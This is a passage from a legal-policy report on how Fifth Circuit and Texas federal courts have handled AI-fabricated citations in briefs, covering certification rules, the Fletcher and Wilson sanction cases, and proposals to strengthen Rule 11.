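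The redraft removes most of this problem, because nobody would need to argue about what counts as AI. Coale noted that the court's draft required a review of "legal analysis" as well as citations, and that one side's analysis loses in every case. Rodriguez and Grossman kept that wording and applied it to every brief, so part of the problem remains. Their certificate covers only the review, so it would still be true if the lawyer had reviewed an argument that turned out to be wrong. But an opponent could question how careful the review had been. A certificate limited to citations and quotations would have been safer.

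Other opponents argued that existing rules were sufficient, as Rodriguez had in 2023. Joshua Cottle of San Antonio wrote that Rule 11(b) was already enough, and attached a version of his argument that ChatGPT had written and he had trimmed. According to the ChatGPT version, Rule 11(b) holds filings to "the highest ethical standards". That overstates what the rule requires, and shows that a lawyer who edits AI output can still miss an overstatement.

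Rule 11 also governs filings in the district courts, not in the courts of appeals. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright made this distinction in its comment and cited the appellate counterpart, Rule 32(d) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule requires a signature, so that an identifiable person takes responsibility for each paper, but it does not list what the signature certifies or mention a reasonable inquiry. Commenters also cited Rule 38, which lets the court award damages for a frivolous appeal but does not obviously cover a fabricated citation in an appeal with some merit. The claim that existing rules already contain the duty is therefore weaker on appeal than in Rodriguez's courtroom, and a certificate would have added more on appeal.

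### A court-wide rule, as Grossman had recommended

Early in 2024, while the proposal was pending, Grossman and Grimm told Law360 that one rule for all the judges in a district would be better than a separate order from each judge. Their article with Brown had recommended that a court publish such a rule in draft and take comments first. The Fifth Circuit had done so, and Grossman had joined Rodriguez in asking it to change the text. When the court dropped the rule in June, she and Grimm approved of the decision.

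This is less inconsistent than it looks, because Grossman's complaint was about inconsistency among trial judges, who each run their own courtroom, while the Fifth Circuit's rule would have applied only to documents filed in the Fifth Circuit. The rule would have added a requirement without replacing Starr's certificate or any other trial judge's order, so a Dallas lawyer might have had to comply with Starr's order in the trial court and then with a different form on appeal.

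Grossman and her co-authors wrote that procedural rules "should be technology-neutral" so that courts need not revise them for each new invention. They urged "caution and restraint" about new disclosure and certification duties, particularly vague or overbroad ones. They preferred no special rule, but if a court insisted on one, they wanted the rule drafted carefully and adopted for all the court's judges after public comment.

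In their comment, Rodriguez and Grossman objected to the proposed rule's drafting, specifically to its singling out AI. They did not mention inconsistency, and they can hardly have objected to certification in principle, since they proposed a broader one. The cited article suggests that they would have preferred no certificate. Grossman's reaction in June supports this for her, but for Rodriguez it is an inference from his other writings.

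### The decision of June 2024

The Fifth Circuit announced on June 10, 2024, that it would not adopt the rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Won’t Adopt AI Rule After Attorney Pushback* (2024). In its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court declined to adopt a special rule on AI in briefs "at this time" and reminded parties and lawyers to check their filings carefully for truthfulness and accuracy, "as the rules already require". It also warned that "I used AI" will not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offense.

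This is closer to the reminder Rodriguez described in the Everlaw interview than to the text he sent the court. It requires no certificate. It is not strictly technology-neutral, because the last sentence names AI. That mention gives some warning but doesn't explain that AI invents cases.

The notice refers to the duties of parties and counsel under appellate Rule 6(b)(1)(B), but Rule 6 deals with bankruptcy appeals. The court evidently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which covers conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar. That rule applies only to lawyers, so it is an odd authority for a reminder that also addresses pro se litigants.

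In Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules*, Grimm called the decision a "wise choice", and he and Grossman hoped other courts would follow it. Daniel Linna expected it to dissuade other judges from issuing AI orders and thought that those who already had should revoke them. The Northern District of Texas, whose appeals go to the Fifth Circuit, still put its own disclosure rule into effect less than three months after the decision.

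The court explained its reasons more fully in February 2026, when it sanctioned a lawyer over an AI-drafted brief. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) wrote that a subcommittee of three judges had recommended against the rule and that the court had agreed. The judges had concluded that existing rules were enough to deter misconduct with generative AI. She cited appellate Rule 46(c), which lets the court discipline lawyers for conduct unbecoming a member of the bar, and the court's inherent power to punish abuse of the judicial process. These powers let the court punish a false brief after it is filed, but they don't instruct filers to check citations beforehand, as a certificate would have done.

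Elrod's dates do not fit the original notice. She wrote that the court appointed the subcommittee in spring 2024 and that it then developed the proposal, but the comment period had already closed on January 4. Perhaps the subcommittee only took over the proposal that spring. She also counted thirteen comments, but the court's index lists seventeen.

Elrod recalled that many commenters had argued that existing rules made the new one unnecessary. Rodriguez and Grossman had not argued this in their email, though the article they cited does. Elrod did not single out any one comment, including theirs, as the reason for the decision.

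## Fabricated citations, sanctions and new certification orders, 2025 to 2026

The Fifth Circuit dropped its certification rule in June 2024, relying on existing rules to deter lawyers from filing material that AI had made up. Eighteen months later, it applied those rules to a brief in one of its own cases.

### Fletcher v. Experian

Robert Fletcher sued the credit reporting agency Experian and the car lender Bridgecrest over a loan that he said an identity thief had taken out in his name. The trial judge found that Fletcher's lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, had not done even a minimal investigation before suing, and ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the defendants' legal fees, most of it under Rule 11. Jaffer appealed, and Heather Hersh of the same firm signed the reply brief.

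Jaffer won the appeal in January 2026, but the Fifth Circuit had already issued a show-cause order over the reply brief on December 18, 2025. The order listed 16 fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misstatements of law or fact. Fifteen of the quotations were attributed to real court decisions and one to Bridgecrest's own brief. Hersh had also written that a decision reversed sanctions when it had affirmed them, and that nobody had served a formal Rule 11 motion when Bridgecrest had.

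Checking only that each case existed would have caught none of the 16 errors. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that AI errors now often take this form, which is harder to spot than an invented case.

Hersh first told the court she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges did not believe her and sent more questions. She then named six sources, including Google Scholar and FindLaw. The judges checked the case summaries on the free sites and found none of the false quotations. The other two sources were generative AI products. Hersh admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly, and said she had used it just to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs. She did not say how she had checked the brief's factual claims, so the court concluded that she hadn't. It also thought she had probably used AI to write her response to the show-cause order.

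The court fined her $2,500 and said it would likely have imposed less if she had accepted responsibility. It relied on appellate Rule 46(c) and its inherent power, because Rule 11 does not govern appeals.

Elrod wrote that the existing rules "are well equipped to handle these types of cases". They were sufficient to punish Hersh, but they may not deter lawyers. Elrod also described a problem "that is getting worse—not better".

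A footnote in her opinion notes that in June 2025 a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Texas found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another case. He did not fine her, but warned that similar conduct would probably lead to a fine. Hersh swore in a declaration that her firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence, candor and respect for court rules. She filed the *Fletcher* brief about three months later, so neither the warning nor the sworn declaration worked. A certificate attached to the brief would have been more specific than the declaration, but a lawyer who evades a court's direct questions might well have signed it anyway.

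### What the counts cover

To show the scale of the problem, Elrod cited French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin's database of court rulings on AI-hallucinated material. On February 18, 2026, it listed 239 American cases in which lawyers were responsible, excluding those involving pro se litigants and judges. By June 25, according to a standing order discussed below, the database had at least 1,148 American cases since June 2023. The June figure is not limited to lawyers, so the two are not directly comparable.

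Both totals exclude errors that no court noticed and errors that lawyers quietly withdrew, and neither total is an error rate. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Alberto Rodriguez, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 54% of lawyers at private American firms used generative AI for at least one work purpose. (Alberto Rodriguez teaches legal writing at Brooklyn Law School and has no stated connection to the judge.) If many more lawyers use the tools, the number of cases can rise even as the typical user becomes more careful.

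Judge Rodriguez and Maura Grossman expected lawyers to learn from the early mistakes. Still, the totals contradict that expectation, even after three years of news stories, training sessions and sanctions.

The totals don't support the case for AI orders either. Crowell & Moring's *Judges' AI orders keep trickling in as fake citations persist* reports that lawyers kept citing fictional cases even after dozens of federal judges had adopted such orders. Charlotin's totals can't provide a fair test, which would compare courts that require certificates with courts that don't and adjust for how much lawyers in each use AI.

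### A sanction where every case was real

The Northern District of Texas has required briefs to disclose generative AI use on the first page since 2024, and a lawyer there broke the rule without citing a fake case. Joy Wilson was suing KIPP Texas, a charter school network, and wanted to show that her former job resembled a new one. Bloomberg Law's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025) identified her lawyer as Javier Perez. He had ChatGPT compare the two job descriptions, and it produced 11 statements about the former job that were not in that job's description. Perez put them in Wilson's sworn declaration as verbatim quotations and relied on them in the brief.

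KIPP's lawyers looked at the job description and told the court that none of the quoted language existed. Perez then filed a notice admitting what he had done and listing the errors.

On October 29, 2025, Judge Ed Kinkeade of the Northern District of Texas ruled in *Wilson v. KIPP Texas, Inc.* that Perez had broken two rules. Under the local rule, his failure to disclose his use of AI counted as a false certification that he had not used it. He also violated Rule 11 by making factual claims that had no evidentiary support. Kinkeade ordered him to pay what KIPP had spent on its reply and to take two hours of classes on AI, and allowed Wilson to file a new brief without the AI material.

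Kinkeade tied the sanction to the false statements and the Rule 11 violation, and he could have imposed it without the local rule. If ChatGPT had compared the two jobs correctly, Perez would still have broken the local rule by not disclosing its use, but would not have violated Rule 11. Beyond what Rule 11 already covers, the disclosure rule therefore applies mostly to accurate work by lawyers who didn't mention their tools. Its defenders can reply that a lawyer who has to write "Generative Artificial Intelligence" on page one may check the rest more carefully.

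The same rule has also given litigants something new to argue about. *AI sanction cases archive* (2025) summarises *Allen v. Amazon*, in which Amazon asked the court to strike a plaintiff's motion because he had not disclosed his use of AI. In December 2025 the court declined to sanction him because he was pro se and had received no earlier warning, but it cautioned him about future filings. This is a mild example of the side disputes David Coale predicted when he opposed the Fifth Circuit's rule.

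### New certificates in Texas

In May 2025, the Southern District of Texas issued *General Order 2025-04* (2025), a reminder that restates Rule 11 and cautions lawyers and pro se litigants against filing AI-drafted papers without checking them, because the technology may produce false content. The order covers the whole court and, unlike Rodriguez's preferred wording, states that risk.

Two judges elsewhere in Texas went further in the summer of 2026. One of them, Ernest Gonzalez, sits in Del Rio, in the same district as Rodriguez. He already required a certificate from lawyers who used generative AI in criminal cases. On June 25, the Western District of Texas' *Standing Order Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extended that requirement to every party in every case before him, with or without a lawyer. Filers who use generative AI must disclose it and certify that they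 have independently verified whatever the tool drafted or helped draft and have not exposed confidential information. His sample form has a blank for the program's name.

In July, Judge Marcia Crone of Beaumont required nearly the same certificate in *Standing Order MC-11*, her own order, which does not bind the rest of the Eastern District of Texas. She acknowledged that AI can help pro se litigants in particular, but warned that courts may dismiss the case of a party who files fictitious authority.

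| Rule or order | Whom it binds | Must filers disclose AI use? | Must they certify a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern District's local rule | Everyone filing briefs in the district | Yes | No |
| Southern District's general order | Everyone filing in the district | No | No |
| Eastern District's local rules | Everyone filing in the district | No | No |
| Gonzalez's order | Parties before him | Yes | Yes |
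| Crone's order | Parties before her | Yes | Yes |

Crone's order is probably the more telling of the two for Rodriguez's argument, because she did not think a reminder and active enforcement were enough. The Eastern District's local rules already warned filers that AI may be inaccurate and that they must verify their work, and Rodriguez had cited one of those rules in support of his own recommended wording. Crone quoted Rule 11 and pointed to the local rules, but still added a certificate. Her colleagues had also been enforcing Rule 11. A month earlier, Judge Amos Mazzant had fined and publicly reprimanded a lawyer for citing a nonexistent case and other misuse of AI, according to TCPAWorld's *Holy Sanctions!* (2026).

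Neither judge explained what the certificate would achieve that Rule 11 had not. Gonzalez took his statement of a lawyer's duty from *Fletcher*, the opinion in which the Fifth Circuit defended its decision not to require certificates.

The wording of the two orders also supports Rodriguez's old complaint about unclear orders. Both require the certificate when AI helps draft a "pleading", but Rule 11 lists pleadings separately from motions and other papers, and most fabricated citations appear in briefs. The judges surely meant any filing, since both orders refer to filings elsewhere, but a lawyer facing sanctions could argue that a brief isn't covered. Gonzalez's form also differs slightly from his order. The order requires filers to verify the parts that AI worked on, while the form requires them to vouch for the legal and factual assertions in the whole document. The form is better because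 it also covers a fake case copied from a colleague's old brief, though only people who used AI have to sign it.

### The case for stronger sanctions

Some critics think Rule 11 is too weak, which is a separate claim from saying that lawyers should disclose their use of AI. Jessica Gunder, a law professor at the University of Idaho, made the first detailed argument that the rule is too weak in *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024). She accepts that failing to check a case violates the rule, but argues that the lawyer will usually escape a sanction, no matter who raises the problem.

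If the opponent raises a fabricated citation, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the paper, and a lawyer who made an honest mistake will gladly do so. If the judge raises it, a show-cause order will ordinarily be for conduct "akin to a contempt of court", according to the rulemakers' 1993 note, which leaves out mere negligence. Gunder gives the example of Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, who found three fake cases with Google's chatbot and passed them to his own lawyer, who filed them unchecked, thinking another attorney had found them. The judge called this extreme carelessness at most, found no bad faith, and imposed no sanction.

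When Gunder wrote, *Mata* was the only one of these cases in which a federal trial court had imposed sanctions. Alberto Rodriguez lists about 50 federal rulings through late 2025 on lawyers who filed hallucinated material, and in more than 40 the court imposed Rule 11 sanctions. Many judges have treated a failure to check the material as enough for sanctions. But in August 2025 a judge in the Eastern District of New York followed the Cohen ruling and declined to fine a lawyer who had cited three nonexistent cases. The month before, a judge in Alabama had to use other powers because Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions.

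The two scholars also disagree about which circuits apply the contempt-like standard when a judge starts the process. Gunder says that every circuit except the Second does. Alberto Rodriguez says that only some do, and he cites a 2007 decision to place the Fifth Circuit among those that ask only whether the lawyer acted reasonably. If he is right, Rule 11 covers careless lawyers in Texas federal courts, and Judge Rodriguez's argument is stronger there than in New York. Under that decision, an admonition may be enough for a first, unintentional offense by a lawyer who has apologised.

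Alberto Rodriguez complains that the penalties are too small to matter. Fines on individual lawyers have ranged from $250 to $7,500. Orders to pay the other side's fees can be far larger, up to $85,567.75 in a Florida matter where a lawyer had misused AI across four cases. But Rule 11 allows fee awards only when the opponent has moved for sanctions, and judges start most of these proceedings themselves. Some judges award fees anyway, as Kinkeade did in Wilson's case, where KIPP had asked him only to strike part of Perez's notice.

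He makes four proposals:

- The federal rules committee should say what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves: confirming that each authority exists and supports the point, and reviewing the argument for logic, clarity and merit. Lawyers could not delegate this to anyone else or to software.
- Judges should apply the same objective standard whether they or the opponent raised the problem.
- The 21-day safe harbor should not protect papers that cite nonexistent authorities.
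- Judges should be able to award fees in proceedings they start themselves.

The first is a request for guidance, and the other three are amendments to the rule's text. None of the amendments requires disclosure. They also don't mention AI, so they are as technology-neutral as anything Judge Rodriguez has suggested.

The safe-harbor amendment has a drafting problem. Alberto Rodriguez writes in his note on it that it would cover fictitious quotations and other false statements of law, but the text covers only "non-existent legal authorities". A brief like Hersh's, with false quotations from real cases, might therefore keep the protection. Alberto Rodriguez also overstates the safe harbor's current effect when he likens it to a gag order. It delays the sanctions motion, but an opponent can still expose the fake case in a reply brief, as Avianca and KIPP did. The opponent may lose the chance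 to recover the cost, though.

Larger penalties may not deter these lawyers. Deterrence works on people who weigh the risk of punishment against the benefit, and Gunder thinks most of these lawyers didn't know what the tool could do. She cites earlier research suggesting that sanctions do little to change the behavior of careless lawyers, who gain nothing from their bad filings. This argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. Elrod and Kinkeade both wrote that the risks are well known, and a larger penalty might change the decision of a lawyer who knows them but skips the check to save an hour.

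### The case for disclosure

Gunder considers Rule 11 weak but does not conclude that lawyers should have to disclose AI use. She thinks the rule's gaps probably explain why judges issue standing orders, but she finds many problems in those orders, including inconsistency and an anti-technology tone. She suggests that a court that wants to act should use its local rules to tell litigants that they may use AI if they comply with Rule 11. The Southern District did nearly that, and Judge Rodriguez's reminder is similar. Although he and Gunder disagree about how strong the existing rule is, they largely agree about what to put on the court's website.

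Raymond Brescia, another law professor, defends disclosure rules in a 2024 article that Alberto Rodriguez summarises. Brescia distinguishes sanctions, which come after the harm, from warnings and orders to disclose AI use, which come before it. He expects sanctions to deter some misconduct but not to prevent the worst harms, so he sees disclosure rules as a complement to them. He also likes that judges can experiment with such rules and adapt them quickly, though Grossman and Grimm had complained about the resulting variety.

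The best support for acting early comes from cases where a fake authority ended up in a court order, or nearly did, because a later fine does not repair that harm very well. Judge Michael Wilner in California admitted in May 2025 that fake authorities in a brief had persuaded or at least intrigued him. He learned that they did not exist only when he tried to read them, and said he might have put them in an order. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge signed an order drafted by the husband's lawyer that relied on nonexistent cases, and the wife had to appeal to get it overturned.

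These cases show why somebody should check citations before the judge rules. They are weaker evidence for requiring disclosure of AI use. Wilner caught the problem by looking up the cited cases, which a judge can do with any brief, whether or not it includes a disclosure.

Opponents have raised another objection since 2024. Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* argues that mandatory AI labels risk intruding on lawyer-client privilege and lawyers' work product. This seems overstated for a certificate that only names a program, but more serious for orders that make lawyers keep their prompts. The article argues more convincingly that a judge who suspects one lawyer isn't reading AI output can enforce Rule 11 against that lawyer without requiring a label from everyone.

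### Rodriguez since 2024

Rodriguez's arguments about AI in filings date from 2023 and 2024, before most of these cases, and reflect his views at that time. His more recent public remarks have been mainly about judges' own use of AI. Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, reported that he uses an AI tool to turn the filings in a case into a timeline, which would take his clerks up to an hour. He also co-authored *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey that found federal judges evenly split between optimism and concern about AI in the judiciary. His remark to MLex that "there are no standards right now" was about courts' internal policies, not lawyers' filings.

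Rodriguez's own practice on sanctions is not clear from these cases, but fabricated citations have reached his district. In February 2026 his colleague Robert Pitman ordered Gary Bledsoe, the president of the Texas NAACP, to explain a brief that cited a nonexistent case and mischaracterised others, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas NAACP President Must Explain AI Fake Citations, Court Says* (2026). Elrod's opinion lists two rulings from the Western District on lawyers' hallucinated filings but does not name the judges.

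The view he took in 2023 still has support among judges close to him. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, co-founded the judges' AI consortium with him, according to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026). Braswell's *Between hype and fear* (January 2026) explains why she had not issued a standing order on AI. She argues that mandatory orders could have unintended consequences, and prefers to ask lawyers to engage with the technology carefully and keep it subject to human judgment.
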